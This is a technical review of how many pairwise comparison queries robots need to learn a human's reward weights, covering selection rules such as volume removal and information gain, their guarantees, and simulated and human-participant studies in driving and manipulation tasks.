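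Jamieson and Nowak's 2011 algorithm exploits this by asking only about pairs whose order earlier answers don't determine. It handles mistakes by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer, which is wasteful. If a person is right 75% of the time, the majority of nine answers is right 95% of the time and provides 0.71 bits of information, while nine different questions could provide up to 1.7 bits. Repetition also fails if the person makes the same mistake every time. In simulations by Canal and colleagues on food preferences in four dimensions, even random questions combined with Bayes' rule located the ideal point better than this method.

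### The guarantee for volume removal

The bounds so far describe ideal strategies. Sadigh proves a bound for a greedy robot, which always picks the question with the highest volume removal. If it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For ε = 0.05 this factor is 3.0, so if the best strategy needs 10 questions to remove a certain volume, the greedy robot removes at least 95% of that volume, on average, with 30.

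The proof relies on a theorem from Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*. A measure of progress is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a question never rises as answers come in, which is a form of diminishing returns. Volume removal under the logistic curve has this property. Let m_A and m_B be the volumes that would remain after answers A and B. The expected removal is

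2 · m_A · m_B / (m_A + m_B)

Earlier answers can only shrink m_A and m_B, and the expression falls whenever either of them does.

The factor ln(1/ε) comes from how quickly the greedy robot catches up with the best strategy. Suppose the best strategy uses k questions, and call the volume by which the greedy robot still trails it the shortfall. Asking those k questions now would make up at least the whole shortfall. Because of diminishing returns, at least one question would make up at least 1/k of it if asked next, and the greedy robot always asks the most valuable question. Each question therefore multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − 1/k, so after ℓ questions at most a fraction e^(−ℓ/k) is left, and k ln(1/ε) questions are enough to reduce that fraction to ε. With k = 10, the greedy robot is guaranteed 65% of the best strategy's volume after 10 questions and 96% after 30.

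Bıyık and Sadigh extend the guarantee to batches of b questions, which multiplies the bound on the number of questions by b. With batches of ten and ε = 0.05, the robot may need 30 times as many questions as the best strategy, or 300 where the best strategy needs 10. Their proof uses only the fact that each batch contains the highest-scoring question, and it assumes that the other nine remove nothing. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. It makes the bound the same for successive elimination as for a batch of ten near-duplicates, so the bound cannot explain why one batch method works better than another.

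Both theorems assume that the weight samples represent the belief perfectly, that the search finds the best question available, and that people err exactly as the logistic curve predicts. The batch theorem also assumes that the random pool is as good as the full range of possible trajectories. Golovin and Krause show that if the robot always finds a question at least half as good as the best one, it needs twice as many questions for the same guarantee. They also show that if each question is expected to remove at most 0.01 less volume than the best one would, the guaranteed volume removed over 30 questions falls by up to 0.3, out of a total of 1. But a local search can find questions much less than half as good as the best one, and no theorem limits how much worse they can be.

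Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't give an absolute number of answers. It only guarantees how well the greedy robot does relative to the best strategy for the trajectories it can show. If the two trajectories in every available pair have the same value of some feature, no strategy can learn that feature's weight, so the greedy robot can meet its guarantee without learning it. Sadigh acknowledges that strict claims about convergence generally can't be made, partly because even the best available question may remove very little volume.

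More seriously, volume does not measure learning under the logistic curve. The volume left after a series of answers is the probability that the robot initially assigned to that exact series. A robot that shows identical trajectories five times therefore removes 97% of the volume, the most that any strategy can remove with five questions, and satisfies the guarantee without learning anything. The simpler update function avoids this problem, but the theorem does not cover it.

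### The guarantee for information gain

Information gain does measure learning, so a similar guarantee for it would be more useful. Bıyık and colleagues give one in *Asking Easy Questions*, with the same factor of ln(1/ε), assuming a finite pool of questions and perfect sampling. Their proof relies on mutual information being submodular. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses that property to show that, when observations are chosen in advance, greedy selection gets at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size.

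The robot instead adapts its questions, and information gain is not adaptive submodular. In the three-candidate example given for the stopping rule, a question that separates the third candidate from the other two provides 0.29 bits at first, but a full bit once another answer has ruled out the first candidate. The guarantee still holds relative to the best list of questions fixed in advance, but does not necessarily hold relative to the best adaptive strategy, which may accept a modest gain now to reach a larger one later. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) notes that greedy selection never makes such trade-offs.

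When answers are never wrong, greedily choosing each question to maximize information gain takes on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the initial probability of the least likely candidate. For 150 equally likely candidates, about the number of caps in the four-feature case, this factor is 6. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that no such bound holds in general when answers are noisy.

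Their counterexample can be illustrated with people who may have misread the instructions and answer in reverse. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, and half of all people answer in reverse. One question reveals only whether this person answers in reverse. Ten others would identify the right candidate by repeated halving, but a reversed answer is as likely as a correct one, so the robot learns nothing about the candidate from any one of them until it knows which kind of person it has. The remaining questions each ask about a single candidate, such as "is it candidate 17?", and reversal does not affect them. The best strategy first checks for reversal and then asks the ten halving questions, 11 in all. A robot that greedily maximizes information gain about the candidates gives the check a score of zero and never asks it. Instead, it tries the candidates one at a time, which takes at least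 512 questions on average.

This counterexample needs a mistake that affects many answers in the same way. The robot's usual model assumes mistakes are independent given the weights, which rules this out, and under that assumption a question that is worthless now stays worthless. The counterexample therefore does not show that information gain performs badly in the standard set-up. It matters for real people if they err consistently, for instance by overlooking the same feature in every comparison.

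Golovin and colleagues propose a different rule that has a guarantee. It groups the combinations of candidate and mistake that lead to the same conclusion, and scores a question by how many pairs of combinations from different groups it is expected to separate, weighted by their probabilities. This score is adaptive submodular, and the rule's expected number of questions is at most 2 · ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p is now the probability of the least likely combination.

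They also compared several rules in simulation, where the task was to find out which of four economic theories described a simulated person who chose between pairs of lotteries, with mistakes following the logistic curve. One rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. With two possible answers, it ranks questions exactly as logistic volume removal does. Uncertainty sampling identified the right theory significantly less often than random questions did, while information gain did better than random. A faster approximation of the new rule, which does not share its guarantee, did better than information gain when each theory's parameters were fixed, but information gain was marginally ahead when the parameters were also uncertain.

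## Query counts in experiments with simulated users

For four features, the calculations above give a range from 8 answers, if the user never errs and every question is perfect, to about 40, if the user answers inconsistently when two options are nearly tied. Researchers could test this range with simulated users, because they can repeat an experiment a hundred times. Most experiments instead fix the number of queries beforehand, plot the weight alignment score after each one and compare how fast each method's curve rises. A total of 60 or 200 queries is therefore the researchers' choice and may be much more than the robot needed.

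### Optimised questions against random ones

Sadigh tested volume removal on the five driving features with a simulated user who never made a mistake. Each drive lasted five time steps, and the robot asked 200 questions. The comparison robot, which did not optimise its questions, picked a random scenario (the starting state and the white car's actions), drew two weight vectors from its current belief and showed the best drive for each. This is a demanding baseline because its questions become more focused as the belief narrows, and both drives are ones that somebody might want. The robot that maximised volume removal still reached significantly higher alignment scores, and after 200 questions its belief was close to the true weights.

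The size of the advantage is harder to judge. Sadigh reports a paired t-test with 1,999 degrees of freedom and a t value of 122. The test therefore used 2,000 pairs of scores, which would fit ten runs of 200 queries each. Neighbouring scores within a run are almost the same, so these pairs provide far less evidence than 2,000 separate runs would. The t value also doesn't measure how many queries the better questions saved.

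Bıyık and Sadigh used randomly drawn questions as a simpler baseline. Their cleanest test was an artificial linear system in which the control inputs are the features, so the robot's physics doesn't limit which combinations of features it can produce. The simulated user erred according to the logistic curve, and each method had ten runs. Choosing questions one at a time gave the highest scores, random questions gave the lowest, and the batch methods, with ten questions per batch, fell in between. Among the batch methods, successive elimination did best and simply taking the ten highest-scoring questions did worst, though some of the gaps between neighbouring methods were not significant.

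Bıyık and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random reward functions for each of five tasks. The simulated users made no errors. Each run had 60 queries, except on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where runs had 90 because learning was slower and the task has six features. The other tasks had three or four features. Before testing for differences, the researchers summarised each run by the area under its alignment curve, to avoid treating neighbouring scores as separate evidence. The determinantal method learned fastest on every task except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination did better.

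### Composing a question or picking one from a pool

Sadigh's second baseline also maximised volume removal, but only over a sampled set of questions. It scored significantly lower than composing the drives from scratch. She then let each method choose the feature difference ψ directly, even if no drives the car could perform would produce it. All the methods did better overall, and optimised questions still beat unoptimised ones, but composing questions no longer had any advantage over picking them from a set.

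The number of dimensions explains this. A feature difference has five numbers, so a sampled set can cover the space reasonably well. A pair of real drives depends on 20 numbers for the orange car's steering and acceleration at five time steps in each drive, plus ten for the white car and the starting state. Random sampling covers that larger space very thinly, and a step-by-step search can find drives that no sample contains.

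The search can also fail. In the 2018 experiments, choosing questions one at a time did poorly on two of the five robot tasks, Lunar Lander and the tosser, a robot that throws a capsule towards two baskets. It did poorly on the same two tasks in 2024. Both times the researchers blamed the search, which got stuck on poor questions, whereas the batch methods picked questions from a pool. The number of variables can't be the whole reason. The tosser has only two joints and two sets of control inputs per throw, so a pair of throws takes eight numbers, while a pair of swimmer trajectories takes 48. Perhaps the slope of the score is a poor guide because a tiny change in a throw can decide whether the capsule hits the rim of a basket.

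The batch methods therefore won on these tasks partly because they drew their questions from a pool. Bıyık and Sadigh's experiment does not show that ten questions at a time work better than one at a time when both come from the same source. The result on the linear system, where the search works well, suggests that one at a time is better.

The stronger argument for pools and batches is that they save time. On driving, the 2024 study measured 36 seconds to compose a question, down from 79 in 2018, and 3.3 seconds per question for the determinantal batch method. It also plotted alignment over the first four minutes of learning, which is enough time for about seven composed questions or about 73 from the pool, so the comparison heavily favored the batch method. But a simulated user answers instantly. If a person took 20 seconds to watch both drives and decide, four minutes would allow about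 four composed questions or ten from the pool, and the batch method's advantage in number of questions would shrink from elevenfold to about two and a half.

### Wrong answers under the two selection rules

The main weakness of volume removal is that it tends to pick near-identical pairs. This weakness doesn't show up with an error-free simulated user, which still identifies the better drive every time. A fair comparison of the two selection rules therefore requires a simulated user that makes mistakes.

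In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues simulated such users by drawing 100 weight vectors of length one for each of four tasks: driving, the tosser, a reaching task for the Fetch robot arm, and a linear system. The first three tasks have four features each. For the arm, these are closeness to the goal, to the table and to an obstacle, and average speed. Information gain and volume removal chose queries from the same pool, and the users answered according to the logistic curve or its "about equal" extension. Information gain learned significantly faster on all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" answer. They report the results as curves and do not state how many queries either rule took to reach a given score.

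Volume removal also led to more wrong answers than information gain, which led to slightly fewer than random questions. The reduction in wrong answers was largest among the early queries, when the robot's belief is still broad, so it can find pairs that differ a lot and still divide the belief.

Each feature is scaled to have a variance of 1 under random controls. For a user with weights of length one, the reward difference between two random trajectories then has a variance of about 2. If these differences follow a bell curve, the user picks the worse trajectory in roughly 27% of random questions, compared with 50% when the two trajectories are nearly identical.

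Further simulations rule out some simpler explanations:

- The pool is not solely to blame for volume removal's poor results. Information gain also won when the robot composed its questions by continuous search, on the three tasks where the researchers tried this.
- The "about equal" answer does more than spare the user some mistakes. When the robot discarded these answers, it learned more slowly on driving, the tosser and the arm, though hardly at all more slowly on the linear system.
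- The robot need not know how small a difference the user notices. With thresholds drawn at random between 0 and 2, allowing "about equal" still beat forcing a choice.

The study also tested the stopping rule on another 100 simulated users. The rule ended the questioning near the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

### One demonstration and ten queries

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) gives relative query counts. In its method, DemPref, the robot uses a demonstration to set its initial belief over the weights w. This belief is proportional to exp(0.1 · w·Φ(demonstration)) rather than uniform, so it favours weights that give the demonstration a high reward. The robot then asks about pairs generated by volume removal.

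The researchers ran each condition eight times on three tasks. They recorded the alignment score after one demonstration and ten queries, then found how many queries a robot without a demonstration needed to reach the same score. It needed 30 on driving and 35 on Lunar Lander, which each had four features, and 20 on the Fetch arm, which had three, so one demonstration replaced 20, 25 and 10 queries, respectively.

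These are the most concrete counts from the early studies, and they fall in the range that the theory suggests. But three features of the experiment limit what one can conclude from them:

- The eight runs on each task all used the same true weights, which the researchers chose by hand because they seemed reasonable. On driving these were 0.5, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.7. The confidence intervals reflect chance variation between runs, not differences between people.
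- A planner that knew the true weights produced the demonstration. A person steering an arm from a keyboard would do worse.
- The set-up specifies 25 queries per run, so the counts of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extending the curves. The paper does not explain which.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three worked better than one on Lunar Lander, but on driving they did so only during the first ten queries. On the arm, three worked worse than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of demonstrations on that task. Poor demonstrations concentrate the belief on the wrong reward weights, and the robot then has to use queries to correct it.

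Other experiments in the study changed the type of question. Asking the user to rank three trajectories taught the robot as much per query as asking for the best of five. This fits the amount of information in each answer, which is at most 2.6 bits for a ranking of three (six possible orders) and 2.3 bits for a choice among five. In another variant, each query asked the user to rank two new trajectories alongside their own demonstration, or the favourite that had since replaced it. When the demonstration was poor, ten of these queries taught the robot as much as about 20 ordinary ones on Lunar Lander and many more than 25 on driving. Part of that gain may come from asking for more per query, so one query in one experiment can teach the robot as much as two in another.

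### Hundreds of queries with eight outcomes

Park and Collins (2026) report much larger query counts in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They simulated assistive robots, such as a powered leg brace that helps a person walk. Each robot has eight control settings, which affect eight outcomes for the wearer. These outcomes stand for measurements such as the energy spent on walking, and serve as the features. In each query, the user tries a new combination of settings and says whether it is better or worse than the previous one.

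Park and Collins's robot does not know in advance which outcomes a setting will produce, so it has to learn a model of them from the trials while it learns the reward. In the driving studies, a model of the car already gives the features of any drive before anyone sees the drive.

They counted the queries needed to predict 90% of new comparisons correctly, averaged over 30 simulated users:

- Random settings took about 958 queries.
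- Information gain, calculated from the outcomes that the robot predicts, took 563.
- The researchers' own rule, boundary lookahead, took 413. It picks the trial expected to leave the least uncertainty across a whole set of settings that the user might find about as good as the current one.

At two minutes per trial, 413 queries would take a real person nearly 14 hours, and 958 would take about 32 hours. When the pairs differed more clearly, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 queries.

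The table collects the counts. "No target" means that the study compares learning curves without stating how many queries a given score takes.

| Study | Tasks (number of features) | Answers | Repetitions | Main comparison | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh, 2017 | driving (5) | error-free | 2,000 paired scores | unoptimised questions; sampled set | 200 asked, no target |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | linear system; driving (4), lander (6), mountain car (3), swimmer (3), tosser (4) | logistic on the linear system, otherwise error-free | 10 on the linear system | random; one at a time | no target |
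| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | linear system (6), driving (4), tosser (4), Fetch (4) | logistic | 100 rewards per task | volume removal | no target |
| Palan and colleagues, 2019 | driving (4), lander (4), Fetch (3) | logistic | 8 runs, one reward per task | no demonstration | 10 plus a demonstration matched 30, 35 and 20 |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2024 | driving (4), tosser (4), Fetch (4), lander (6), swimmer (3) | error-free | 100 rewards per task | random; one at a time | 60 asked (lander 90), no target |
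| Park and Collins, 2026 | assistive robot (8) | noisy, mostly on near ties | 30 users | random; information gain | 413, against 958 and 563, for 10% error |

### Why 413 and not 40

For a linear reward and comparisons spread evenly in all directions, 10% error corresponds to a cosine of 0.95, the precision assumed in the theory. Reaching 10% error in Park and Collins's experiment requires a more precise estimate, because they tested their robot on deliberately hard comparisons. They scaled rewards from 0 to 1 and sorted the test pairs into four groups by the gap between the two rewards. Two of the groups had gaps below 0.08.

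Near ties like these require a far better estimate. Suppose a linear estimate is 18.2 degrees off. It then misorders about 0.1% of pairs whose rewards differ by one standard deviation of the reward gap, 6% of pairs with half that difference and 38% of pairs with a tenth of it. Reducing the 38% to 10% requires an angle θ of about 4.5 degrees, which takes about 17 times as many answers because the number needed grows with 1/θ². The choice of test pairs can easily account for the difference between 50 queries and 413.

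Learning a reward with more features also takes more answers. Going from four features to eight roughly doubles the information needed for a cosine of 0.95, from 7.2 to 14.5 bits. With a feature difference of length 3, the Cramér–Rao estimate rises from 40 answers to 216.

The simulated users' rewards were also nonlinear. Park and Collins drew each one from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curved functions, and their robot learned with the same kind of model. Such a user may like more assistance only up to a point, or only when walking feels stable. Even a simple nonlinear reward can add many unknowns. A linear reward over eight outcomes has eight weights, but adding every square and every product of two outcomes brings the total to 44. When the robot used a linear reward model instead, its error levelled off above 10% despite further queries.

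Wrong answers probably explain less of the difference. The simulated users got 24% of comparisons wrong at a gap of 0.02, 8% at 0.04, and only 0.2% at 0.08. Increasing the noise raised all the counts and increased the relative advantage of choosing questions well.

### The share of good questions and the share of few features

A robot may need few queries because it chooses its questions well or because the designer gave it a short list of features. Park and Collins isolate the effect of question choice by using the same eight outcomes for all three selection rules. Compared with random settings, information gain cut the query count by a factor of 1.7 and boundary lookahead cut it by a factor of 2.3. Both reductions are useful but much smaller than the tenfold one needed to go from hundreds of queries to tens.

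The advantage of information gain also shrank as the researchers added outcomes, and with the largest number they tried, information gain needed more queries than random settings did. They suspect that when there are many dimensions, the rule tends to pick queries in regions with little data, where candidate rewards disagree only because they extrapolate differently. This is less likely with linear rewards, because a weight learned in one region applies everywhere.

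For linear rewards, a calculation can separate the two savings. Under the scaling used in the 2019 experiments, an answer to a random question carries at most about 0.22 bits on average. A question with a reward difference of 3 carries up to 0.72. Dividing the bits needed for a cosine of 0.95 by these figures gives the least number of answers:

| Features | Random questions | Reward difference of 3 every time |
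|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 10 |
| 20 | 160 | 49 |

Asking better questions reduces the count by a factor of about 3.3, and cutting the features from 20 to four reduces it by a factor of about 4.9. Real counts would be higher than those in the table, which were calculated as if every answer gave entirely new information and clear contrasts never ran out. The number of features matters even more as the remaining candidates get closer together, as in the Cramér–Rao estimates above.

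A robot can learn a reward with three to six features from tens of comparisons even when the questions are fairly ordinary, and active selection can reduce the number within that range.

A robot that predicts preferences more accurately does not always choose better settings. After 1,000 queries, Park and Collins had each robot choose the settings with the highest learned reward. Boundary lookahead predicted preferences better than information gain, but its choices were only about as good when all settings were available. Its choices were better when the researchers restricted four of the eight settings to narrower ranges and had the robots choose again.

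### What simulated users cannot show

In the noisy experiments on linear rewards, the simulated user errs according to the logistic curve, and the robot interprets the answers using that curve or a close approximation. Simulated users also never get bored, misread the screen or change their minds halfway through. When the simulated user makes no errors, the robot still allows for mistakes, so it learns less from each answer than it could. In the passing example, if the robot had known that the person never errs, one answer would have been enough to settle on the cautious candidate, but the logistic update left that candidate's probability at 0.58. These experiments therefore measure neither the fewest answers possible nor the number that a fallible person would have to give.

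Drawing weights evenly from all directions also produces unrealistic drivers: half prefer being close to the other car, and half prefer being misaligned with the road. Few real drivers have either preference, and a designer could build that into the starting belief. Knowing the signs of all four weights would provide four of the 7.2 bits needed. In this respect, the simulations may overstate the number of queries real people would need to answer.

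The most serious limitation is that, in all the studies here except Park and Collins's, the user's reward is defined as a weighted sum of the same features the robot uses. Some weight vector therefore reproduces every preference exactly, and the alignment score measures only how close the robot's estimate is to that vector. If the designer had left out something that people care about, the simulated user's reward would omit it too, and the score could still reach 1.

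Park and Collins partly avoided this by also testing their robot on users whose rewards came from other families of functions, including polynomials and small neural networks. After 1,000 queries, its error was between 6% and 8% in every case. This supports their flexible reward model, but the error of their linear model never fell below 10%, even with users whose rewards were merely curved.

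## Query counts in studies with people

Studies with real participants have asked each person for 6 to 150 comparisons per task. A real person's weights are unknown, so researchers usually can't compute an alignment score and have mostly asked participants to rate the learned behaviour instead. They have also usually fixed the number of comparisons in advance. That number is therefore a query budget, not a convergence count, which is the number of answers after which the learned reward meets some standard or stops changing. In a session with a budget of 20 queries, the learned reward may have converged after 12, or it may have needed 60.

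### Similar drivers, different throwers

Sadigh asked each participant only 10 driving questions, but she started the robot with a reference distribution over the weights rather than a uniform one, so the answers only had to adjust it to the individual. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate drives that the computer planned with three sets of weights: the average of the final belief, a slightly altered copy and a heavily altered copy. The heavily altered copy was a sanity check, while the slightly altered copy was a harder test of whether the learned weights were better than similar ones.

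Participants preferred the drives planned with the learned weights. Most participants ended up with very similar weights, so Sadigh did not conclude that the robot had learned individual tastes. She attributed this similarity to the limits of her features and simulator. The reference distribution may have contributed too. If it already described how most people want a car to drive, participants would have liked the result even if they had answered no questions. Ratings of a drive planned from the reference distribution alone could have tested this.

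Ten answers would probably not have been enough if the robot had started from a uniform prior, since five features require at least 10 even when the person never makes a mistake. A designer therefore can't tell from the study how many answers it takes to learn a driver's reward from scratch.

Bıyık and Sadigh asked far more questions. Ten people each answered 150 about driving and 150 about the capsule-throwing tosser. The robot chose the questions in batches of ten, using volume removal and successive elimination. According to the 2024 journal version by Bıyık and colleagues, the participants were 18 to 53 years old and had never used either simulation.

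People's driving weights were again similar. Eight people's weights matched what the researchers call natural driving, while the other two people's weights differed in how they treated collisions. One of these two preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The robot's estimates of these two people's weights also remained less certain. Ten people are too few to show how common such drivers are, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

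Bıyık and Sadigh judged that 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving. They tested this in one scenario with the car's speed fixed, so the computer planned only the steering. Every candidate drive therefore had the same value for the speed feature, and an error in that feature's weight could not affect the result.

People differed much more on the tossing task, where the researchers had told them to aim for whichever basket they liked. Bıyık and Sadigh sorted the learned weights into four groups:

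- People who aimed for the far, green basket but thought the near, red one better than a complete miss.
- Three people who preferred the red basket.
- People who wanted the green basket and would rather see a long miss than a hit on the red one, since a long throw is at least an attempt at green.
- People who resembled the first group but whose weights remained much less certain. They did not know how to judge a throw that landed between the baskets.

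The four features measure the length of the throw, its height, the number of flips and the distance to the closest basket. None of them records which basket the capsule reached, so the robot can only represent a preference for the green basket as a preference for long throws combined with a dislike of missing. This works because one basket is further away than the other. The researchers judged that 100 answers gave reasonable convergence on this task.

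*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a doctoral thesis, used a more complicated reward and also found that the learned weights were very close from driver to driver. Ten people each answered 50 driving questions, from which the robot learned two sets of weights per person. Participants then rated drives planned with the learned weights and with perturbed ones, as in Sadigh's study. According to the thesis, the weights were similar because legal driving takes up only a very small part of all possible rewards.

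If most people want nearly the same driving, a robot could start from an average driver's weights and ask very few queries. Queries would be useful mainly for the few people whose preferences differ. To test whether a robot has learned something personal, researchers could have people choose between a drive planned with their own weights and one planned with another participant's. Using perturbed weights for the second drive is a weaker test, because they may produce driving that nobody wants.

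### Whether people can answer the questions

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two selection rules, volume removal and information gain, with human participants. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 in a reaching task with a Fetch robot arm. For each task, a participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each rule. The questions were in random order so that participants did not know which rule had chosen each one. For every question, participants had to choose one of two trajectories, with no "about equal" option.

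After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it had been to choose and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not distinguish, while information gain largely avoided them. This difference was significant for driving and tossing but not for the Fetch arm. The theory predicts such near-identical pairs when logistic volume removal chooses from a large pool.

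At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants saw two trajectories, one planned with each rule's learned weights. They rated how strongly they agreed that trajectory A matched their preferences better than trajectory B, and on average they significantly favoured the information-gain trajectory. The researchers left the Fetch arm, the only physical robot in the study, out of this test because planning an optimal movement for it took too much computation.

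The labeling may have favored information gain, because the paper describes trajectory A as the information-gain one throughout and people tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them. Swapping the labels for half the participants would have removed this effect. The study also compared the two trajectories only with each other. The result supports using information gain when a person will answer 15 questions, but both trajectories could still have differed from what the person wanted.

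### Asking for the reason as well

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) tried to learn more from each comparison by adding a feature query, which asks the person which feature was most responsible for their choice of trajectory. They used seven driving features, including speed, distance to other cars and a preference for the right-hand lane.

Their model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. The chance of naming feature f is

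P(f | w) ∝ exp(β · w_f · |ψ_f|)

where ψ_f is the difference in that feature between the two trajectories and β sets how reliable people are. As printed, this formula makes people unlikely to name a feature they strongly dislike, because its weight is negative. The formula that the researchers use to estimate β takes the size of the contribution regardless of sign, which is presumably what they intended.

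In the passing example, the beliefs in the hurried, balanced and cautious candidates were 0.10, 0.32 and 0.58 after the person chose the drive that stays behind. If the person also says that the gap to the other car was the reason, and β is 1, the beliefs become 0.02, 0.23 and 0.75. With seven features, naming one can provide up to 2.8 bits, on top of the one bit from the comparison.

Ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature query, which they could skip if unsure. The robot learned one reward from each set. Participants then chose between drives planned with the two rewards in each of ten test environments. They chose the drive planned with the feature-query reward 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted and for combining safety and efficiency.

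Each enriched query contains two questions, so answering 20 of them takes more effort than answering 20 plain comparisons. But participants did not seem to mind. On seven-point scales, they rated the feature queries an average of 5.8 for usefulness and 6.3 for improving their ability to compare.

Basu and colleagues had found signs of the same improvement in an earlier pilot study. They estimated β for the comparisons at 1.6 when people answered plain queries and 5.65 when people also named a feature. At a reward difference of 0.5, people with these values would choose the better drive 69% and 94% of the time, respectively. The researchers point out that the two methods chose different questions. With feature queries, the robot picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which may be easier to compare. The researchers also had to estimate each person's true weights to count mistakes,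 so an error in that estimate would look like the person's mistake.

### Assigning participants a reward

Some researchers tell participants what to prefer, so that the true reward is known. In the user study by Tung and colleagues, each person answered six queries per task about a delivery robot and a robot arm moving over a table. Arrows drawn over a picture of the scene showed the trajectories. The researchers told participants, for example, that the delivery robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. They could then correlate the learned reward with the reward they had set. Participants found the queries from the researchers' method, CRED, less mentally demanding and easier to evaluate.

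Six comparisons provide at most six bits, less than the 7.2 that four features require from a uniform prior. The table task was easier in one respect, because two of its four features hardly matter. Its true weights were −0.1 for passing over fruit, −0.1 for accessories, −2 for electronics and −1 for the length of the path. A robot that learns to avoid electronics about twice as strongly as long paths has therefore learned nearly all of the reward.

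Merker and colleagues conveyed the assigned reward by showing participants three trajectories that were good under it. Participants then answered ten queries for each of two tasks. In some conditions, an explanation first named the feature the robot was still unsure about. The researchers showed the queries in simulation because an arm that performs arbitrary movements near people is unsafe. A safety filter would remove the dangerous movements, but then people would only see acceptable behaviour, and the robot could not learn what they reject.

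With an assigned reward, researchers can also measure regret, which is the reward lost by planning with the learned weights instead of the true ones:

regret = average over the belief of [w_true·Φ(best trajectory for w_true) − w_true·Φ(best trajectory for w)]

Errors in the learned weights add no regret unless they change what the robot does. If the weights are 20 degrees off but produce the same trajectory as the true weights, the regret is zero. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) adds up only the fall in regret during the participant's own rounds, which separates the person's contribution from what the robot had already learned. A measure like this would have been useful in the 2017 driving study, but it requires the true weights.

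*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* also had by far the most participants. It recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded five of the 106 who finished because they took more than 100 minutes, leaving 101. Most of the other studies had between 10 and 22 participants, and the DemPref study on a physical Fetch arm had 15. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) recruited 42, all students at one university and none older than 32. The Prolific sample was also young, with 73 of the 101 participants under 35.

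People who are assigned a reward resemble simulated users because they know what the right answer depends on, though they may misread the scene or forget the instructions. A study with assigned rewards can measure how well people communicate a goal through comparisons, but not whether the robot's features capture what they themselves want, because the researchers wrote the goal in terms of those features.

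### Budgets and convergence counts

The table uses the Cramér–Rao estimate from the theory to give a rough idea of what each query budget could achieve. Its angles are new calculations that assume a uniform start and feature differences of length 3, and they are least reliable for the smallest budgets. A random guess would be off by 90 degrees on average.

| Study | Features | Answers per person | Typical error | How the researchers judged success |
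|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh, 2017 | 5 | 10 | 48° | ratings against perturbed weights |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018, driving | 4 | 70 of 150 | 14° | watching the planned drives |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018, tossing | 4 | 100 of 150 | 11° | watching the planned throws |
| Basu and colleagues, 2018 | 7 | 20 plain comparisons | 51° | choices in ten environments |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | 4 | 15 per rule | 30° | rating one final pair |
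| Tung and colleagues, 2026, table | 4 | 6 | 47° | correlation with the assigned reward |

Six to 20 queries are too few to estimate a reward precisely from a uniform prior, but they were enough to show that one method beats another. A designer who reads that a robot "learned from 15 queries" therefore also needs to know what it had learned by then and what it knew at the start.

Bıyık and Sadigh's figures of 70 and 100 answers are the closest to convergence counts, and both are above the 40 or so that the theory suggests for four features. But the researchers set no numerical criterion and judged by watching when the planned behaviour looked right. The 2024 version describes the driving as "qualitatively converging". They also report one count for the whole group instead of one per person. The belief changed only after every tenth answer, so the counts are precise to ten answers at best.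 Sensible driving is also a lower standard than driving the way a particular person prefers.

*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) is better designed to find such a count. Its queries teach the robot how a feature should depend on the context, so its numbers do not apply directly to learning weights. After 50 practice queries, participants answered 100 queries about distance to a person and 100 about distance to a stove. The researchers then trained separate models on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers. Participants rated and ranked these models and an untrained one without knowing which was which. If a participant rated the 100-answer model no higher than the 50-answer model, about 50 answers would have been enough for that person.

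Researchers could also test how well the learned reward predicts answers kept out of the training data. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), 15 licensed drivers answered 100 actively chosen queries and then 75 standard test queries, which were used to measure how many answers the learned reward predicted. With such data, one could retrain the model after every ten answers and see where its accuracy levels off. At 85% accuracy, 75 test answers from one person give a standard error of about four percentage points, so one would have to average over participants to find that point.

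No model can predict inconsistent answers, so the researchers would also need to know how often people repeat their choice when asked the same question again. If each answer independently matches the person's real preference 90% of the time, two answers to the same question agree only 82% of the time. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants answered the same 25 questions about robot navigation in virtual reality and in two flat views. Their answers could differ because they were inconsistent or because the view changed. Asking some questions twice in the same view would separate the two causes.

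In some studies the robot decides how often to ask, so the number of queries is a result of the study. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) had 22 people answer questions while a simulated car was driving, with five drives for each of three algorithms. The car could ask, for instance, whether the person would rather slow down or overtake on the right. In the driving experiments, the paper's own algorithm needed fewer queries on average than either of the others and scored higher. The count depends on the rule for deciding when to ask, so it may be lower or higher than the number needed to learn the person's weights.

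### What participants hear before they start

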